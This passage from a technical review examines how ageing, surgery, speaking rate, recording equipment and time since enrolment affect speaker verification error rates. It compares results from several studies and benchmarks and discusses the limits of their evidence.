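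Within any one session, by contrast, two recordings of a patient were as similar as two recordings of a healthy person, and on average slightly more so, even after surgery had rebuilt part of the mouth. The network could represent these unusual voices without having been trained on similar ones, but it had difficulty matching a patient's new voice to the old one.

The study's 60 healthy controls attended only one session, so it did not measure how much a voice ordinarily changes over several weeks. Such change may account for some of the added errors, but it cannot account for all of them, because the patients' voices became more like their original recordings six and twelve months after surgery, even though more time had passed.

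Halpern and colleagues obtained a similar result with ECAPA-TDNN and far fewer people. For six patients with mostly advanced tumours, the EER was 1.00% when both recordings were made before surgery, 6.35% when the trials included recordings from the month after surgery, and 3.50% when they included recordings from about six months after. For another six patients, who had early-stage tumours, the EER rose only from 0% to 0.13%. Their genuine scores did not differ significantly between trials with two recordings from before surgery and trials with two from after it, so a lasting change again did little harm by itself.

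In Halpern and colleagues' study, the patients whose speech had deteriorated most also had the highest individual EERs, with a correlation of −0.87 between EER and an automatic measure of intelligibility. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found practically no correlation between EER and intelligibility in samples of 500 speakers or more, but the two studies measured different things. Halpern and colleagues scored each later recording against the same patient's speech before surgery, so their measure reflects how much the voice had changed. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues measured how clear a person's speech was at one time, and a person who is hard to understand can still be easy to recognise.

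Human listeners may be less sensitive than the system to such changes. Fifteen Dutch listeners rated whether pairs of recordings from the second group of patients came from the same speaker. The system's scores tended to be lower when the two recordings differed more in how impaired they sounded (correlation −0.43), but the listeners' ratings had no significant relationship with that difference (−0.16). This is weak evidence because it comes from only 50 pairs from six patients.

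The same pattern appears with ordinary ageing over longer periods. Singh and colleagues found that genuine scores fell as the years between recordings increased, while impostor scores barely changed.

### Slow speech

Speaking rate appears to have a much larger effect. InterBias-SV used recordings from Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud. The mean EER was 10.8% at normal speed, 16.7% when software slowed both recordings, and about 35% when it slowed only one. The released code sets the slow speed at three quarters of normal. If slow talking alone had this effect, it would be one of the most likely causes of recognition errors on older voices.

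Much probably depends on how the software slows the recording. The simplest way is to stretch the signal, as when a record plays too slowly. This replaces the signal $x(t)$ with $x(\alpha t)$ and moves every component at frequency $f$ to $\alpha f$. At $\alpha = 0.75$, the pitch falls by five semitones and all the formants drop by a quarter, a much larger change than speaking more slowly would cause. *A Comprehensive Investigation on Speaker Augmentation for Speaker Recognition* (2024) compares the result to creating a new speaker. Time-scale modification lengthens the speech but leaves pitch and formants unchanged. Kamel and colleagues call their method "time-scale perturbation", which could refer to either technique.

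Tong, Zheng and colleagues (2022) used the pitch-preserving method on VoxCeleb recordings in *Deep Representation Decomposition for Rate-Invariant Speaker Verification*. They enrolled speakers at normal speed and tested them at 15 other speeds. Their baseline network, a descendant of the x-vector, had an EER of 3.99% at normal speed, 4.32% at 0.8 times normal speed, 4.75% at 0.7 and 5.84% at half speed. Slowing one recording to 0.7 raised errors by about a fifth, whereas a smaller slowdown in InterBias-SV more than tripled them. The two tests use different networks and recordings, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a difference.

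The errors may also come from how engineers train these networks. To get more training speakers, they stretch or compress existing recordings and label the altered copies as new people. The *Wespeaker* (2022) toolkit does this at 0.9 and 1.1 times the original speed, and Kamel and colleagues use it for some of their networks. If they also stretched their test recordings in the simple way, some of the networks had learned in training to treat a recording and its altered copy as different people.

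Chen, Han and colleagues (2022) tested changes in pitch and tempo separately in *Build a SRE Challenge System*, an account of their entries in two speaker recognition contests. Adding copies that differed only in pitch lowered the network's EER on VoxCeleb's original test list from 0.947% to 0.867%, while adding copies that differed only in tempo raised it to 0.973%. A shift in pitch thus created a useful new "speaker", but a change of tempo did not.

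This matters for ageing because a copy at 0.9 times the original speed has a pitch 10% lower, about the same drop as in Icelandic women's average pitch between their twenties and 60. Networks trained this way may have learned to treat a drop of that size as a change of speaker. The comparison is imperfect because slowing a recording also lowers all the formants uniformly, and ageing does not. It is also much less relevant to a woman who enrolled last week than to one who enrolled decades ago.

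Tong and colleagues also tested 42 people who actually spoke slowly, using a Chinese collection of recordings in which people say the phrase "Hi, Mia" at three speeds. A network trained on all three speeds had an EER of 1.25% on slow speech and 1.13% on normal speech. For a network trained only on normal speech, the figures were 2.51% and 1.89%, a larger gap. Fast speech caused far more errors, with an EER of 4.64% even after training on all speeds, probably because a hurried two-word phrase contains so little sound to analyse. Older people's slower syllables therefore look like a minor cause of errors. Their longer pauses probably matter even less, provided that the system removes silence before it computes the embedding, as this one did.

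### Which causes have direct evidence

The direct evidence supports one mechanism, in which a change in someone's voice between two recordings lowers the genuine scores, but that evidence comes from cancer patients, whisperers, actors and software. None of these studies measured whether a healthy 80-year-old's voice varies more from week to week than a 30-year-old's, which would have to be true for this mechanism to explain a gap between age groups. Higher jitter in old age does not establish this, because jitter measures variation from one vocal fold vibration to the next.

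The idea that older voices become more alike has less support. Chen and colleagues suggested that this and the uneven numbers of men and women explain why diarization systems so often confused the speakers in *SeniorTalk*, but they tested neither explanation. The narrowing gap between men's and women's pitch in the Icelandic recordings makes the first plausible. The uneven numbers explain little by themselves. Chen and colleagues count 69 men and 131 women, although they also describe the ratio as one woman to three men. If people from a group with those counts paired up at random, about 55% of the conversations would be between two people of the same sex, compared with 50% in a balanced group.

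If men's and women's voices become more alike with age, this would raise impostor scores only in trials that compare a man with a woman. Scoring those trials separately for older and younger speakers could test the idea. The cancer patients' stable false acceptance rate is only weak evidence against it, because surgery alters each mouth differently, while ageing may move many voices in the same direction.

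The evidence that errors arise because the network represents older voices poorly is also indirect. Larger training sets help. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues mixed patients and healthy people of all ages, the EER fell from 5.19% with 50 speakers to 0.90% with 3,000, with a fifth of the speakers reserved for testing in each case. Training on slow speech also reduced errors on slow speech. However, a network trained only on celebrities represented patients' voices consistently within a session. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would mean training otherwise identical networks on sets of speakers that differ only in age, then comparing them on the same older and younger people.

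## Verification accuracy by age group

Only a few studies have compared how accurately the same system verifies younger and older adults. All of them test pretrained networks, so they cannot separate the effect of an older voice from the effect of too little training on older voices. They can show whether a gap exists and roughly how large it is, as long as the age groups differ in little besides age.

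### Patients over 55 in a clinical trial

The most carefully matched comparison is *Factors Affecting the Performance of Automated Speaker Verification* (Ehghaghi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether a verification system could detect people who join the same drug trial twice at different sites. Some people do this for the payment, and it distorts the results. The study used 7,084 recordings, averaging 37 seconds of speech, from 659 English-speaking participants aged 55 to 80 in an Alzheimer's trial. Every 12 weeks for 48 weeks, the participants described pictures and listed words that began with a given letter or belonged to a category. The researchers used TitaNet, a network trained on VoxCeleb, telephone conversations and audiobooks, without further training on the participants' speech.

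The EER for the whole collection was 3.1%. The researchers also split the participants at age 70 and compared each person only with others in the same group. The groups had similar cognitive test scores and about 16 recordings per person. The EER was 3.62% for the 197 people aged 70 or under and 4.20% for the 195 people over 70.

The older group's EER was 0.58 percentage points higher, or about a sixth higher in relative terms. The paper gives no confidence interval, and the trials are far from independent because each person takes part in many of them. In a group of this size, one person supplies about 0.5% of the genuine trials, so a handful of people whose recordings vary a great deal could produce the whole difference. The paper also omits the ratio of men to women in each age group. The EER was 4.98% when men were compared only with men and 5.13% when women were compared only with women,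 so a group with more same-sex pairs would have a higher EER at any age.

Faults in the recordings had effects of about the same size as age. The researchers compared groups of 103 to 197 speakers for each factor:

| Factor | Lower EER | Higher EER | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3.62% (70 or under) | 4.20% (over 70) | 0.58 |
| Background noise | 2.90% (none) | 3.54% (some) | 0.64 |
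| Clarity of speech | 2.85% (clear) | 3.41% (unclear) | 0.56 |
| Interruptions by the clinician | 2.90% (none) | 3.38% (some) | 0.48 |
| Accent | 2.01% (non-native) | 2.97% (native) | 0.96 |

These factors can overlap. Unclear speech, for example, may itself be a result of age.

Disease severity affected verification accuracy more than age did. The researchers sorted the recordings by score on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of cognition, from healthy (above 26) to severe Alzheimer's disease (below 15). Greater severity raised the EER by about 1 to 1.5 points, both with all available speakers and with only 25 per level. Different people's embeddings were also more similar in the moderate and severe groups than in the healthy and mild ones. This gives some support to the idea that voices become more alike with age, although the evidence concerns dementia and comes from only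 25 people per level. Severely ill patients may also have said less in each recording, but the paper gives the amount of speech only for the whole collection.

The EER thresholds, 0.73 for the younger group and 0.74 for the older, are weak evidence in the same direction. In the simple score model, higher impostor scores raise this threshold and lower genuine scores reduce it. If the difference is more than rounding, the errors for older patients came mainly from their voices resembling one another, and a single threshold for everyone would cause them more false acceptances rather than more false rejections.

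The study provides little evidence of how old and young speakers differ, because all the participants were at least 55, the two groups' average ages were probably only about a decade apart, and nearly everyone had dementia.

### Volunteers by decade of life

Common Voice, the collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud, covers a wider range of ages. In *SVeritas*, a benchmark of verification under many conditions, Baali, Bisht and colleagues (2025) grouped Common Voice speakers by sex and decade of life and compared people only within the same group. The table gives the EERs of two of the six networks they tested, ECAPA-TDNN and ReDimNet. ReDimNet was the most accurate of the six on clean Common Voice recordings.

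| Age | Women | ECAPA-TDNN | ReDimNet | Men | ECAPA-TDNN | ReDimNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teens | 112 | 14.08% | 13.82% | 112 | 5.02% | 4.53% |
| Twenties | 582 | 5.41% | 3.67% | 582 | 8.16% | 6.62% |
| Thirties | 240 | 4.67% | 2.94% | 240 | 3.80% | 2.69% |
| Forties | 140 | 4.08% | 2.47% | 140 | 3.09% | 1.79% |
| Fifties | 110 | 5.54% | 2.88% | 126 | 2.68% | 1.39% |
| Sixties | 49 | 11.11% | 5.60% | 57 | 4.15% | 1.66% |
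| 70 and over | 17 | 6.56% | 1.64% | 69 | 11.96% | 8.89% |

Error rates do not rise steadily with age. Both networks verified men in their fifties and sixties far more accurately than men in their twenties, and teenage girls had the highest error rate of all. Averaged across both sexes and the four networks trained to tell speakers apart, the EER is 7.6% for people in their twenties, 5.3% for those aged 30 to 59 and 8.0% for those over 60. Older people therefore appear to be at a much larger disadvantage when compared with the middle group than with people in their twenties.

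Men over 70 may be a real exception. Five of the six networks had their highest error rate for men in this group, and 69 speakers is not a tiny sample. The result is also consistent with the rise in men's pitch after about 60. The women's figures are harder to attribute to ageing, because no known change in the larynx would make women hard to recognise in their sixties and easy to recognise after 70. There were only 49 women in their sixties and 17 over 70, so a few unusual voices or poor recordings are a likelier cause. Results also depended heavily on the network. For the women in their sixties, ReDimNet had an EER of 5.60% and TitaNet had an EER of 24.69%.

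Baali and colleagues conclude that men and women over 60 consistently do worse than younger groups. Their table contradicts this, since men in their sixties had a lower EER than men in their twenties with all six networks. Their paired t-tests treat each network as a separate observation, although every network was tested on the same speakers. The tests can therefore show that the same people are hard to verify with several networks, but not that other people of that age would be hard to verify too.

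The benchmark also reports results by age for a second collection, EARS, which has excellent recordings but only two speakers over 65, both women. Every impostor trial in that group therefore compares the same two people. Their EER was 0.73% with ReDimNet and 26.28% with WavLM-Base, a general speech model not trained to tell speakers apart. With only two speakers, neither figure can be generalized to women of that age.

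### Twelve networks and three age groups

Kamel and colleagues also used Common Voice for their InterBias-SV benchmark, with 12 networks and three broad age groups. They do not state the age limits of each group. They tested the original recordings and copies passed through telephone codecs, which compress speech for transmission. GSM, the codec in the table, was used in early digital mobile phones.

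| Speakers | Mean EER | minDCF | Mean EER with GSM codec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 11.1% | 0.449 | 12.7% |
| Middle-aged | 13.4% | 0.449 | 15.8% |
| Older | 13.0% | 0.420 | 14.3% |
| All ages together | 10.8% | 0.462 | 12.7% |

The older group's EER was 1.9 points higher than the young group's, but the middle-aged group's was slightly higher still. This pattern fits poorly with an effect that grows with age. It also conflicts with the SVeritas figures, in which people in their forties had the lowest average error rate. Both benchmarks draw on the same collection, so the difference suggests that the choice of speakers and trials can change results as much as age does.

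The benchmark's five general speech models, which few engineers would choose for verification, account for roughly three quarters of the overall average EER. Across the three age groups and four telephone codecs, their mean EER was about 24.8%, compared with about 5.6% for the seven networks trained for speaker recognition. A gap of 1.9 points in the overall average could therefore reflect a small gap in the better networks or a large one in the worse.

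The order reverses under the minDCF, and older speakers have the best result. The two measures can disagree because the minDCF, which here gives false acceptances a weight of 99, is reached at a much stricter threshold than the EER.

The lower minDCF is nevertheless weak evidence that older people are easier to verify at strict thresholds. Each network scored about 3,300 trials per age group, half of which should be impostor trials under the benchmark's design. One false acceptance among some 1,670 impostor trials adds 99/1,670, or about 0.06, to the detection cost, while the older and young groups differ by only 0.03. Each network's minDCF therefore depends on a few impostor pairs with unusually high scores. Averaging over 12 networks helps only if these pairs differ between networks.

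Telephone codecs may affect older speakers more than young ones. Kamel and colleagues calculated the EER expected if the effects of age and codec added up, then compared it with the actual EER. For the seven networks trained for speaker recognition, older speakers' EER was 2.2 points above the expected value with GSM and 1.2 points above it with AMR, another mobile codec. For young speakers, the differences were 0.1 and −0.6 points. These networks' average EER is under 6%, so an extra 2.2 points is large and would matter to a telephone bank. But one old network, the x-vector, exceeded its expected value by 10.1 points in one of the 12 combinations of age and codec, so it may account for much of the average excess. For the five general models, older speakers' EER with GSM was 4.4 points below the expected value.

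In the same benchmark's VoxCeleb test, the mean EER was almost the same across age groups, at 16.8% for young speakers, 16.3% for middle-aged speakers and 16.7% for older ones. The ages are estimates, and errors in them would put some people in the wrong group, making the groups look more alike than they are. Older celebrities who still give interviews may also have better-preserved voices than other people their age.

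### Impostors of the same age

In the InterBias-SV table, the EER is lower for all ages together than for any single age group. If age did not affect how alike two strangers sound, the combined EER should lie between those of the groups. The Alzheimer's trial shows the same pattern, with an EER of 3.1% for everyone and 3.62% and 4.20% for the two age groups, although the people in the age groups also had more recordings each.

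One explanation is Doddington's finding that false acceptances become rarer as the age difference between two speakers grows. When the difference was 40 years or more, the false acceptance rate was lower by about a factor of ten, depending on the system and the test condition. A test with speakers of all ages therefore contains many easy impostor trials, which lower the error rate.

A rough calculation shows the size of this effect. Suppose that the decline is steady, so that two people who are $d$ years apart in age produce $10^{-d/40}$ times as many false acceptances as two people of the same age. If the ages in a test are spread evenly over a range of $L$ years, the average of this factor over all pairs is

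$$\bar{f}(L) = \frac{2}{kL} - \frac{2\,(1-e^{-kL})}{(kL)^2}, \qquad k = \frac{\ln 10}{40} \approx 0.0576$$

For a test with people aged 20 to 80, $L$ is 60 and the average is 0.42, while for people aged 75 to 85, $L$ is 10 and the average is 0.83. At the same threshold, the test of older people would therefore produce about twice as many false acceptances, even if old voices were no harder to tell apart than young ones.

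In the score model, doubling the false acceptances at the original threshold is equivalent to raising the mean impostor score from 0.10 to 0.13, which increased the EER from 1.1% to 1.5% in the earlier example. The age range alone could therefore raise the EER by about a third. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the calculation assumes a regular decline that Doddington's abstract does not specify, and his systems predate today's embedding networks.

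A test of people aged 25 to 35 would also be harder, because the impostors would be close in age to the target speakers. This effect distorts comparisons between a test of old people and a standard benchmark with speakers of many ages, but not comparisons between age groups of equal width, such as the decades in SVeritas. It can also favour older people when their group has no upper age limit. A group of everyone over 60 may span 30 years or more, so its impostors can be easier to reject than those within a single decade.

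### People aged 75 to 85

The *SeniorTalk* corpus provides the most direct test of verification on very old voices. Chen and colleagues recorded 101 conversations, each 25 to 50 minutes long, between pairs of people aged 75 to 85 from 16 Chinese provinces. The pairs talked in quiet rooms at care facilities, with a phone placed at an equal distance from both speakers. The researchers cut the conversations into sentences and removed those with overlapping speech or noise. They then fine-tuned three networks pretrained on VoxCeleb, using 91 of the conversations, and tested them on the 20 people in the other ten. The validation set instead used new sentences from the 182 people in the training data.

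| Network | EER, validation set | EER, new speakers (PLDA) | EER, new speakers (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x-vector | 12.0% | 14.6% | 19.3% |
| ResNet | 4.4% | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 8.9% | 11.5% | 10.2% |

The lowest of these error rates is about nine times the 1.12% that an ECAPA-TDNN network reached on VoxCeleb. Chen and colleagues attribute the difficulty to features of ageing voices such as unstable pitch and imprecise articulation. Their test cannot show this, because it has no younger speakers and no results from before the networks were fine-tuned on older speakers. Younger people recorded in the same rooms might have had similar error rates, and the networks might already have been this inaccurate before fine-tuning.

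The small number of speakers is another limitation. The test has 10,000 genuine and 10,000 impostor trials, but only 20 speakers. Each speaker supplies about 500 of the genuine trials, and each of the 190 possible pairs of speakers appears in about 53 impostor trials on average. If the false rejection rate varied from person to person with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the standard error of the average would be 2.2 points. Treating the genuine trials as independent would give a standard error of 0.3 points at an error rate of 10%, which is far too low.

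Some of the errors may come from overfitting to the 182 people in the training data, a problem that does not depend on speakers' age. Chen and colleagues suspect that ECAPA-TDNN, the largest network, overfitted, because it did worse than the smaller ResNet with PLDA scoring. Their validation results are stronger evidence of overfitting in the ResNet, whose EER was 4.4% for people it had trained on and about 11% for new ones.

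The clips were also very short, at 2.35 seconds on average. Shangguan and colleagues measured the effect of clip length in the *OpenSVBench* benchmark, which has 9.15 million trials from 16 public sources and tests all systems without further training. On VoxCeleb clips, the mean EER of the 18 systems was 31.2% with half a second of speech and 4.7% with three seconds. On CN-Celeb, which contains Chinese celebrity speech, it was 36.1% and 15.6%. These speakers were not selected for age, yet the systems' mean EER on three-second CN-Celeb clips, slightly longer than the average SeniorTalk clip, was about the same as that of the fine-tuned networks on people over 75.

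Dialect is another possible explanation, since the people in SeniorTalk came from both northern and southern China and many spoke with regional accents. In OpenSVBench, the accent and dialect trials had a mean EER of 24.8% across the 18 systems, and even the leading systems had EERs of around 20% to 22%. Of the benchmark's 11 groups, only the trials that compare speech from different genres were harder, with a mean EER of 27.4%.

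Neither comparison can replace a younger control group. Shangguan and colleagues warn that their groups mix several causes, such as language, device and speaking style. Their dialect trials also involve a change of accent or dialect, whereas a person in SeniorTalk presumably kept much the same accent throughout a conversation.

SeniorTalk is an easy test in other respects. Each person appears in only one conversation, so both recordings in a genuine trial come from the same day, room and phone. The test therefore leaves out the changes in health, mood and equipment that would occur between a bank customer's calls. The rooms were also quiet, and the researchers removed noisy sentences. However, ten of the 190 pairs of speakers were conversation partners who shared a phone, which makes them harder to tell apart than strangers with different phones. Some participants may also have had dementia,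 which raised error rates in the Alzheimer's trial. Chen and colleagues offered several topics of conversation to allow for cognitive decline, but they do not report how common it was.

The direction of the combined bias is therefore unknown. Age could account for several points of the EER in SeniorTalk or for none of it. A comparison with pairs of younger adults from the same provinces, recorded with the same phones and cut into clips of the same length, would answer much of the question.

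### How large the gap is

The comparisons that include a younger group support a difference in EER of between zero and three percentage points. In relative terms, older speakers' EERs were 16% higher than the youngest group's in the Alzheimer's trial and 17% higher in the Common Voice test in InterBias-SV. In SVeritas, the average EER for people over 60 was 50% higher than for people aged 30 to 59, but only 4% higher than for people in their twenties. There was no gap in the VoxCeleb test.

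The Alzheimer's trial is the closest match for a system with an EER of about 4% and over half a minute of speech. It suggests a gap between age groups of about half a percentage point, or roughly one more false acceptance per 200 impostor trials and one more false rejection per 200 genuine trials. None of the comparisons supports a gap as large as the one between SeniorTalk and VoxCeleb.

The gap could be larger than these studies suggest. People over 70 who contribute to Common Voice chose to record themselves online, and they are probably healthier and more used to devices than others their age. In VoxCeleb, errors in estimated age put some speakers in the wrong age group. Other factors could exaggerate the gap, such as dementia or background noise that is more common in recordings of older people. Sampling error can make the gap look larger or smaller, and none of the studies gives a confidence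 interval that accounts for the number of speakers.

These EERs also do not show how the age groups would compare at one shared threshold, as in a real service. Kamel and colleagues say their age comparisons do not measure this, and the other studies did not measure it either.

The evidence is thinnest for the oldest speakers, for whom the concern is greatest. The Alzheimer's trial included no one over 80, and the SVeritas test included only 86 Common Voice speakers over 70. No study here compares people over 80 with younger adults recorded in the same way.

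## Voices that change after enrolment

Template ageing depends on how long ago a person enrolled, unlike a performance gap between age groups. A bank that still uses an embedding from 2016 compares every new call with the customer's voice from that year, although their voice, telephone and surroundings may all have changed. Genuine scores therefore drift down, while impostor scores stay about the same because a stranger's voice never resembled the enrolled one.

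### Falling scores and a fixed threshold

In the simple score model, ageing leads to more rejections of genuine users if the threshold stays fixed. In the model's starting case, a threshold of about 0.35 puts both error rates at 1.1%. Suppose that ageing lowers the mean genuine score from 0.65 to 0.55 and changes nothing else. At the old threshold, the system still accepts 1.1% of impostors, but it now rejects about 6% of genuine users. The EER rises only to 3.0%, because it is measured at a new, lower threshold where the two error rates are equal. Most longitudinal studies report EERs, so they understate the extra rejections that users would face if the threshold stayed the same.

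Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Voiceprints to User Entities*, measured both effects on SMIIP-TV, a set of Mandarin recordings that 373 people made with a phone app over 90 days. After about a year, 118 of them recorded again. The researchers enrolled each person with their earliest recording, used an ECAPA-TDNN network, and set the threshold to accept about 2% of impostors in the first three days.

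| Time since enrolment | Mean genuine score | False rejections | False acceptances | EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 day | 0.538 | 29.8% | 2.0% | 9.7% |
| 60–100 days | 0.495 | 40.7% | 1.8% | 11.2% |
| 365–450 days | 0.446 | 55.6% | 1.4% | 14.0% |

Over a year, the equal error rate (EER) rose by 4.3 percentage points and the false rejection rate by 25.8 points. False rejections were high even on the first day because each speaker enrolled with a single recording and the threshold was strict. The fall in the mean genuine score accounts for the increase. If genuine scores are roughly normal, the first row of the table implies a standard deviation of 0.12. With that standard deviation, means of 0.495 and 0.446 predict false rejection rates of 43% and 60%, slightly above the observed rates. ReDimNet2, a better network, had fewer false rejections, but its rate still rose from 5.19% to 12.96%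 as the time since enrolment grew.

In *Investigating Long-Term and Short-Term Time-Varying Speaker Verification*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) found that genuine scores declined slowly over 90 days, while impostor scores fluctuated within a narrow range. The result comes from 58 people who kept recording throughout, and the researchers built each person's template from all of that person's first-day recordings. Hardly any of the decline can be ageing in the ordinary sense, because most of the speakers they recorded were college students and their families, and a student's larynx does not age noticeably in three months.

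Kelly and Hansen (2015) found a similar drift over three years in MARP, a collection of recordings that 60 people made at regular intervals in consistent conditions. In *Evaluation and calibration of short-term aging effects in speaker verification*, they tested an i-vector system, a statistical predecessor of the x-vector. The EER for men rose from 2.4% when the sessions were several months apart to 4.4% when they were three years apart. An earlier study of MARP, which Singh and colleagues review, had found the effect of up to three years insignificant compared with the ordinary variation between sessions. It used an older kind of system, and noisier scores make a small drift harder to detect.

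### Ten to forty years

Singh and colleagues extended the measurement to spans of decades. Their English data came from VoxCeleb, restricted to 371 men and 299 women from the United States to reduce variation in accent and nationality. Their Finnish data came from interviews with Helsinki residents, recorded between the 1970s and 2013 at intervals of about 20 years. They scored both sets with the same ECAPA-TDNN network, trained on VoxCeleb2.

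| Years between recordings | English, men | English, women | Finnish, men | Finnish, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60% | 1.59% | 5.12% | 10.04% |
| 5 | 2.98% | 3.05% | – | – |
| 10 | 3.49% | 3.89% | – | – |
| 20 | – | – | 18.68% | 21.67% |
| 40 | – | – | 51.61% | 40.61% |

In English, the equal error rate (EER) roughly doubled over ten years, though not smoothly. The highest EER for women, 3.91%, came when recordings were only two years apart. In Finnish, the system performed close to chance after 40 years, but only 13 people had recordings that far apart, compared with 56 at about 20 years.

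The researchers also fitted a linear mixed-effects model to the individual scores:

$$S_i = \mu + \beta\,\delta_i + \gamma$$

where $S_i$ is the score of trial $i$, $\mu$ the average score at a gap of zero, $\delta_i$ the number of years between the two recordings, and $\gamma$ a random term for other influences, such as background noise. The slope $\beta$ is the change in normalised score per year.

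| Slope per year | English, genuine | English, impostor | Finnish, genuine | Finnish, impostor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | −0.128 | −0.014 | −0.246 | −0.002 |
| Women | −0.357 | −0.014 | −0.183 | −0.001 |

Genuine scores fell 9 to 180 times as fast as impostor scores. For Finnish men, the modelled score starts at 8.66 for genuine trials and −0.87 for impostor trials. After 40 years the genuine score is 8.66 − 40 × 0.246 = −1.18 and the impostor score is −0.95, so on average a man's voice matches his own earlier recording no better than it matches a stranger's, which is consistent with the EER of 51.61%. Singh and colleagues conclude that ageing affects Finnish speakers less than English ones, but their slopes support this only for women, because the slope for men is steeper in Finnish.

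In English, women's scores fell almost three times as fast as men's. Ai, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *VoxAging*, also found that verification worsened more for women in a larger collection of web video. Over ten years the EER rose from 4.15% to 6.77% for women and from 3.54% to 4.09% for men. Both results fit the Icelandic measurements, in which pitch changed before the age of 60 only in women. Among the Finnish speakers the order was reversed. Many of the men may have reached the age at which men's pitch rises during the 40 years, but with so few speakers the reversal may also be chance.

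Ai and colleagues collected videos of 226 English and 67 Mandarin speakers who published weekly for up to 17 years. They tested seven networks on gaps of up to ten years in English and four in Mandarin. The selected results below show the EER at the shortest and longest gaps, along with the English EER at four years for comparison.

| Network | English, 0 years | English, 4 years | English, 10 years | Mandarin, 0 years | Mandarin, 4 years |
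|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDINO | 6.19% | 7.27% | 9.17% | 17.70% | 20.16% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 4.07% | 4.52% | 5.36% | 11.15% | 14.75% |
| ERes2Net-large | 2.89% | 3.22% | 3.87% | 10.52% | 13.72% |

The networks that were most accurate at the start generally lost the least accuracy over time. In English, the better networks' error rose by about one point over a decade, a smaller effect than in the VoxCeleb study. In Mandarin, ECAPA-TDNN's error rose by 3.6 points in four years, eight times its rise in English over the same period. This is probably because the network represents Mandarin recordings poorly to begin with and so is more sensitive to changes in them, not because Mandarin speakers' voices age eight times as fast.

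Ai and colleagues' cleaning procedure may have made the drift look smaller. To remove clips of the wrong person, they computed face and voice embeddings and kept the clips that clustered together, so a recording in which someone's voice had changed a lot was more likely to be discarded. They tried to limit this by using templates from different periods instead of a single template.

Verification errors are much more common when the recordings being compared were made many years apart. Qin and colleagues built test lists from VoxCeleb in which the two genuine recordings were at least 5, 10, 15 or 20 years apart and the impostors always shared the speaker's sex and nationality. A ResNet had an equal error rate of 10.42% on the list with gaps of at least 20 years, compared with 1.94% on VoxCeleb's standard hard list, where impostors also share the speaker's sex and nationality. Software estimated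 the speakers' ages from their faces, and its estimates differed by an average of 7.7 years from another set of age labels for VoxCeleb, so some of the supposed 20-year gaps were probably shorter.

### Speeches in parliament

*VoxKnesset* (Marmor, Zulti and colleagues, 2026) matched 2,300 hours of speeches in the Israeli parliament, from 2009 to 2025, with official records of the birth year and sex of 393 members, so their ages did not have to be guessed. Each member's earliest year served as enrolment. For every gap of up to 15 years, the impostors were members of the same sex who were as old as the enrolled member would be by then, which excluded impostors who would be easy to reject because their age was very different. The EER of the most accurate network rose from 2.15% to 4.58% over 15 years.

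The later figures come from few people. Half the members have recordings spanning 3.4 years or less, and only 47 have recordings spanning more than ten. The shortest and longest intervals therefore compare different groups of people, and the longest include only politicians who kept their seats for over a decade.

Shangguan and colleagues used VoxKnesset and VoxPopuli, a multilingual collection of parliamentary speech, for the ageing trials in *OpenSVBench*. There are 28,325 genuine and 276,562 impostor trials. The 18 systems ranked almost identically on the two sources, with a rank correlation of 0.94, the highest of any group in the benchmark. A system is therefore unlikely to do well on VoxKnesset because of a quirk of the Israeli parliament.

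However, the systems differed widely. Two networks of the same family, one trained on VoxCeleb and the other on a large Chinese collection, had EERs of 3.6% and 12.3% on the ageing trials. This 8.7-point difference is over three times the increase that Marmor and colleagues measured across 15 years. The benchmark has no matching trials from the same speakers without a time gap, so its EERs can be used to compare systems on ageing trials but not to measure how much error the years added.

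Time had a small and uneven effect in the benchmark by Kamel and colleagues. The mean EER of their 12 networks on VoxCeleb was 16.8% with no time gap, 17.7% at one year, 18.0% at three and 17.6% at five. As in the age-group comparisons, an average over all 12 can hide a rise of one or two points in the networks that engineers would use. The time gaps are also based on when the videos appeared online, which may be long after they were recorded.

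The zero-gap figure is also doubtful, because Kamel and colleagues placed no restriction on its pairs. Some may be from the same video, which would make the baseline too easy and the effect of time look larger. Others may be years apart, which would make the effect look smaller.

### Microphones, codecs and rooms

Recording equipment changes over the same years as voices do. Kelly, Drygajlo and Harte (2012), in *Compensating for ageing and quality variation in speaker verification*, point out that a change in recording quality becomes more likely as the interval between recordings grows. When a parliament buys new microphones, or a video maker replaces a laptop microphone with a studio one, the same speaker sounds different in later recordings. A system that compares these with an earlier recording gives a lower genuine score, even if the voice has not changed.

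A telephone codec can raise the error rate more than a few years between recordings does. In Kamel and colleagues' VoxCeleb test, the GSM codec raised the mean EER from 16.8% to 19.5% when there was no time gap, more than three times the difference that five years made to clean recordings. The effects of time and codec were roughly additive. For the seven networks trained for speaker recognition, the two together raised the EER by an average of only 0.24 points more than the sum of their separate effects.

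One safeguard is to keep the conditions constant, as in MARP. Zhang and colleagues instead selected recordings after the fact, keeping only those made in a bedroom or dormitory, with normal background noise, by people who reported feeling normal. This lowered the false rejection rate on the first day from 29.8% to 16.4%, so changes of place and health account for nearly half of those rejections. But the rate in this subset still rose to 29.7% after 60 to 100 days. That 13-point increase is as large as the one in the full data, so the recorded differences in setting do not explain the drift. People may still have held the phone differently or spoken more casually once the task became routine.

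The choice of baseline matters just as much. Two excerpts from one interview share a microphone, a room and a mood, so if a test counts them as "zero years apart", the effect of losing those similarities is mistaken for ageing. When Singh and colleagues left out pairs from the same session in English, the yearly fall in genuine scores became 22% smaller for men and 11% smaller for women. They could not do this in Finnish, where each person has a single session per period. The rise from 5.12% to 18.68% for Finnish men therefore includes the effects of changing interviews and of changes in recording equipment between decades. Qin and colleagues found that pairs from the same video are far easier than any others. The standard VoxCeleb lists do not exclude these pairs, so part of the fivefold difference between their two lists is not due to age.

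The random term in Singh and colleagues' model can absorb noise that varies from session to session, but if microphones improve steadily over the years, the improvement correlates with the gap $\delta_i$ and the slope $\beta$ includes it in the estimated effect of ageing. Filming everyone in the same place has a similar limitation. The Israeli parliament offers a fairly constant acoustic environment, but Marmor and colleagues acknowledge that recording conditions there probably changed over 16 years and that they cannot separate the effect of those changes from ageing.

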